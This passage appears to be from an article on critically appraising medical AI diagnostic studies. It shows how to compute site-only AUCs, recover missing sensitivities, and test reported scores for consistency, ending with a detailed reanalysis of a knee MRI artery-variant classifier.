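The class counts for each site, which readers need to judge a pooled AUC, are often in flow diagrams, tables of patient characteristics or supplements even when the results section omits them. For two sites, the AUC from knowing only the site is

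(1 + a − b) / 2

where a is the share of all diseased cases that come from the site with the higher prevalence, and b is that site's share of the non-diseased cases.

*Predictive deep learning model based on contrast-enhanced mammography for breast cancer diagnosis* lists 24 malignant and 26 benign lesions at one centre, and 27 and 29 at the other. The formula gives 0.50, so knowing the centre does not help predict the diagnosis.

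With more than two sites, readers can rank the sites by prevalence and count the pairs. Tian and colleagues reported their three test sets separately. If they had merged the sets, a rule based only on which set a patient belonged to would have had an AUC of 0.64, mainly because of the matched internal set.

Reports sometimes publish counts only for groups of hospitals. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) developed a program that looks for signs of distress in recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. Obstetricians labelled 15.9% of the recorded time as abnormal at the 11 development hospitals and 17.4% at the three outside ones. A classifier given only the hospital group would have an AUC of 0.51. But the main text gives a single total for the 11 development hospitals, so readers can't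 tell how much prevalence varied among them, or whether that variation raised the internal AUC of 0.880.

The counts also help recover a missing sensitivity. For the internal test, the main text gives a specificity of 0.810 and an NPV of 0.947 but no sensitivity. At a prevalence of 15.9%, the sensitivity works out to about 0.76. The internal test set was a random tenth of the deliveries, so its prevalence may have differed slightly from 15.9%. At 15% the sensitivity would be 0.74, and at 17% it would be 0.78.

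### Too few figures, or impossible ones

Some reports omit details needed to reconstruct the test set. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried to rebuild the two-by-two tables behind 2,456 published results and found too little information for a third of them.

*Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) discusses a study of AI for detecting bleeding in the brain. The AI flagged 122 of 620 scans, and 105 of those showed bleeding. The study doesn't report how many of the other 498 did. If none did, sensitivity was 100% and specificity 96.7%. If 50 did, sensitivity was 68% and specificity 96.3%. The published figures therefore narrow specificity to a small range, as long as missed bleeds were fairly rare, but leave sensitivity almost unknown.

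Antonijevic and colleagues fill such gaps by adding assumptions about which values are plausible. They tried this on a breast MRI study with 74 malignant and 108 benign lesions, using only the lesions that MRI had flagged. Their estimates of 77 and 106 were close, but the 95% range for the benign lesions was 40 to 295. A version that also used the total number of patients was closer, at 73 and 109. However, its median estimate of the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, which is impossible when 28 of about 109 benign lesions were false positives. The close totals are therefore weak evidence that the method works.

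Other reports contain figures that cannot all be true. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a program that checks for this. Given the numbers of diseased and non-diseased cases, it searches for whole-number counts of true positives and true negatives that would produce every reported score after rounding. If no such counts exist, the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong, but finding a match doesn't prove that the scores are right.

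Fazekas and Kovács had earlier applied a similar check to more than 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in retinal images. Most of the papers ranked programs by figures that were not directly comparable, even though the teams had used the same test images.

### A full reading: an artery variant on knee MRI

*Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI* (Aihara, Barros and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for an arterial variant that runs between the shinbone and a muscle behind the knee, where surgical instruments can injure it. The abstract reports an F1 of 0.979 on the internal test set, and an F1 of 0.786 and an AUC of 0.97 at another hospital. Between 0.4% and 6% of people have the variant.

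The developers found possible cases by searching radiology reports for the variant's name, and added 1,200 random exams whose reports did not mention it. Radiologists then labelled every image and reclassified about 241 of the possible cases as normal, which would be about one in six of the 1,441 normal exams. These exams might be unusually difficult, or their reports might have said that the variant was absent. The developers split the exams by patient, and the internal test set had 166 exams with the variant and 289 without, a prevalence of 36.5%.

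According to the text, the external test set had 617 exams, 37 of them with the variant, but the published counts (35 true positives, 1 false negative, 18 false positives and 536 true negatives) add up to only 590. Two digits in the true negatives were probably swapped, because 563 brings the total to 617 and fits the reported specificity of 0.969, while 536 does neither. The corrected counts still include only 36 exams with the variant, and the prevalence formula also gives 36. If there was a 37th and the classifier missed it, sensitivity was 0.946 instead of 0.972.

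The paper gives no such counts for the internal set, but readers can recover them. No whole number out of 166 rounds to the reported sensitivity of 0.975. Since 162 out of 166 is 0.9759, the researchers apparently cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. The other internal scores are also consistent with this.

| | Internal | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with the variant | 166 | 36 |
| Found | 162 | 35 |
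| Exams without it | 289 | 581 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3 | 18 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| PPV | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Aihara and colleagues attribute the drop in PPV to the lower prevalence and describe specificity as stable. If only the prevalence had changed, PPV would have been 0.85. The false-positive rate also tripled, although some of the increase could be chance because the internal set had only three false positives.

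The paper rightly reports the two sets separately, because a rule that used only the hospital would have had an AUC of 0.74 on a merged set. It also uses the same threshold for both tests. That threshold was chosen to give the best F1 on tuning data in which 39% of exams showed the variant, so a higher threshold might give a better F1 where the variant is rare.

Suppose a clinic runs the classifier on 10,000 knee exams and 1% of them show the variant. With the outside sensitivity and specificity, it would find 97 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag 307 other exams, a PPV of 24%. At a prevalence of 0.4%, PPV would be 11%, and at 6% it would be 67%. Given the published interval for specificity (0.953 to 0.983), PPV at 1% prevalence could be from 17% to 37%.

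Three false alarms per case may be acceptable, because a radiologist can check a flagged exam by rereading the images. The sensitivity is harder to rely on. The classifier found 35 of 36 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.995. In addition, the developers found the outside cases by searching reports for the word "aberrant", so radiologists had probably noticed most of them already. The classifier is meant to help find the cases radiologists overlook, and it may find a smaller share of those.
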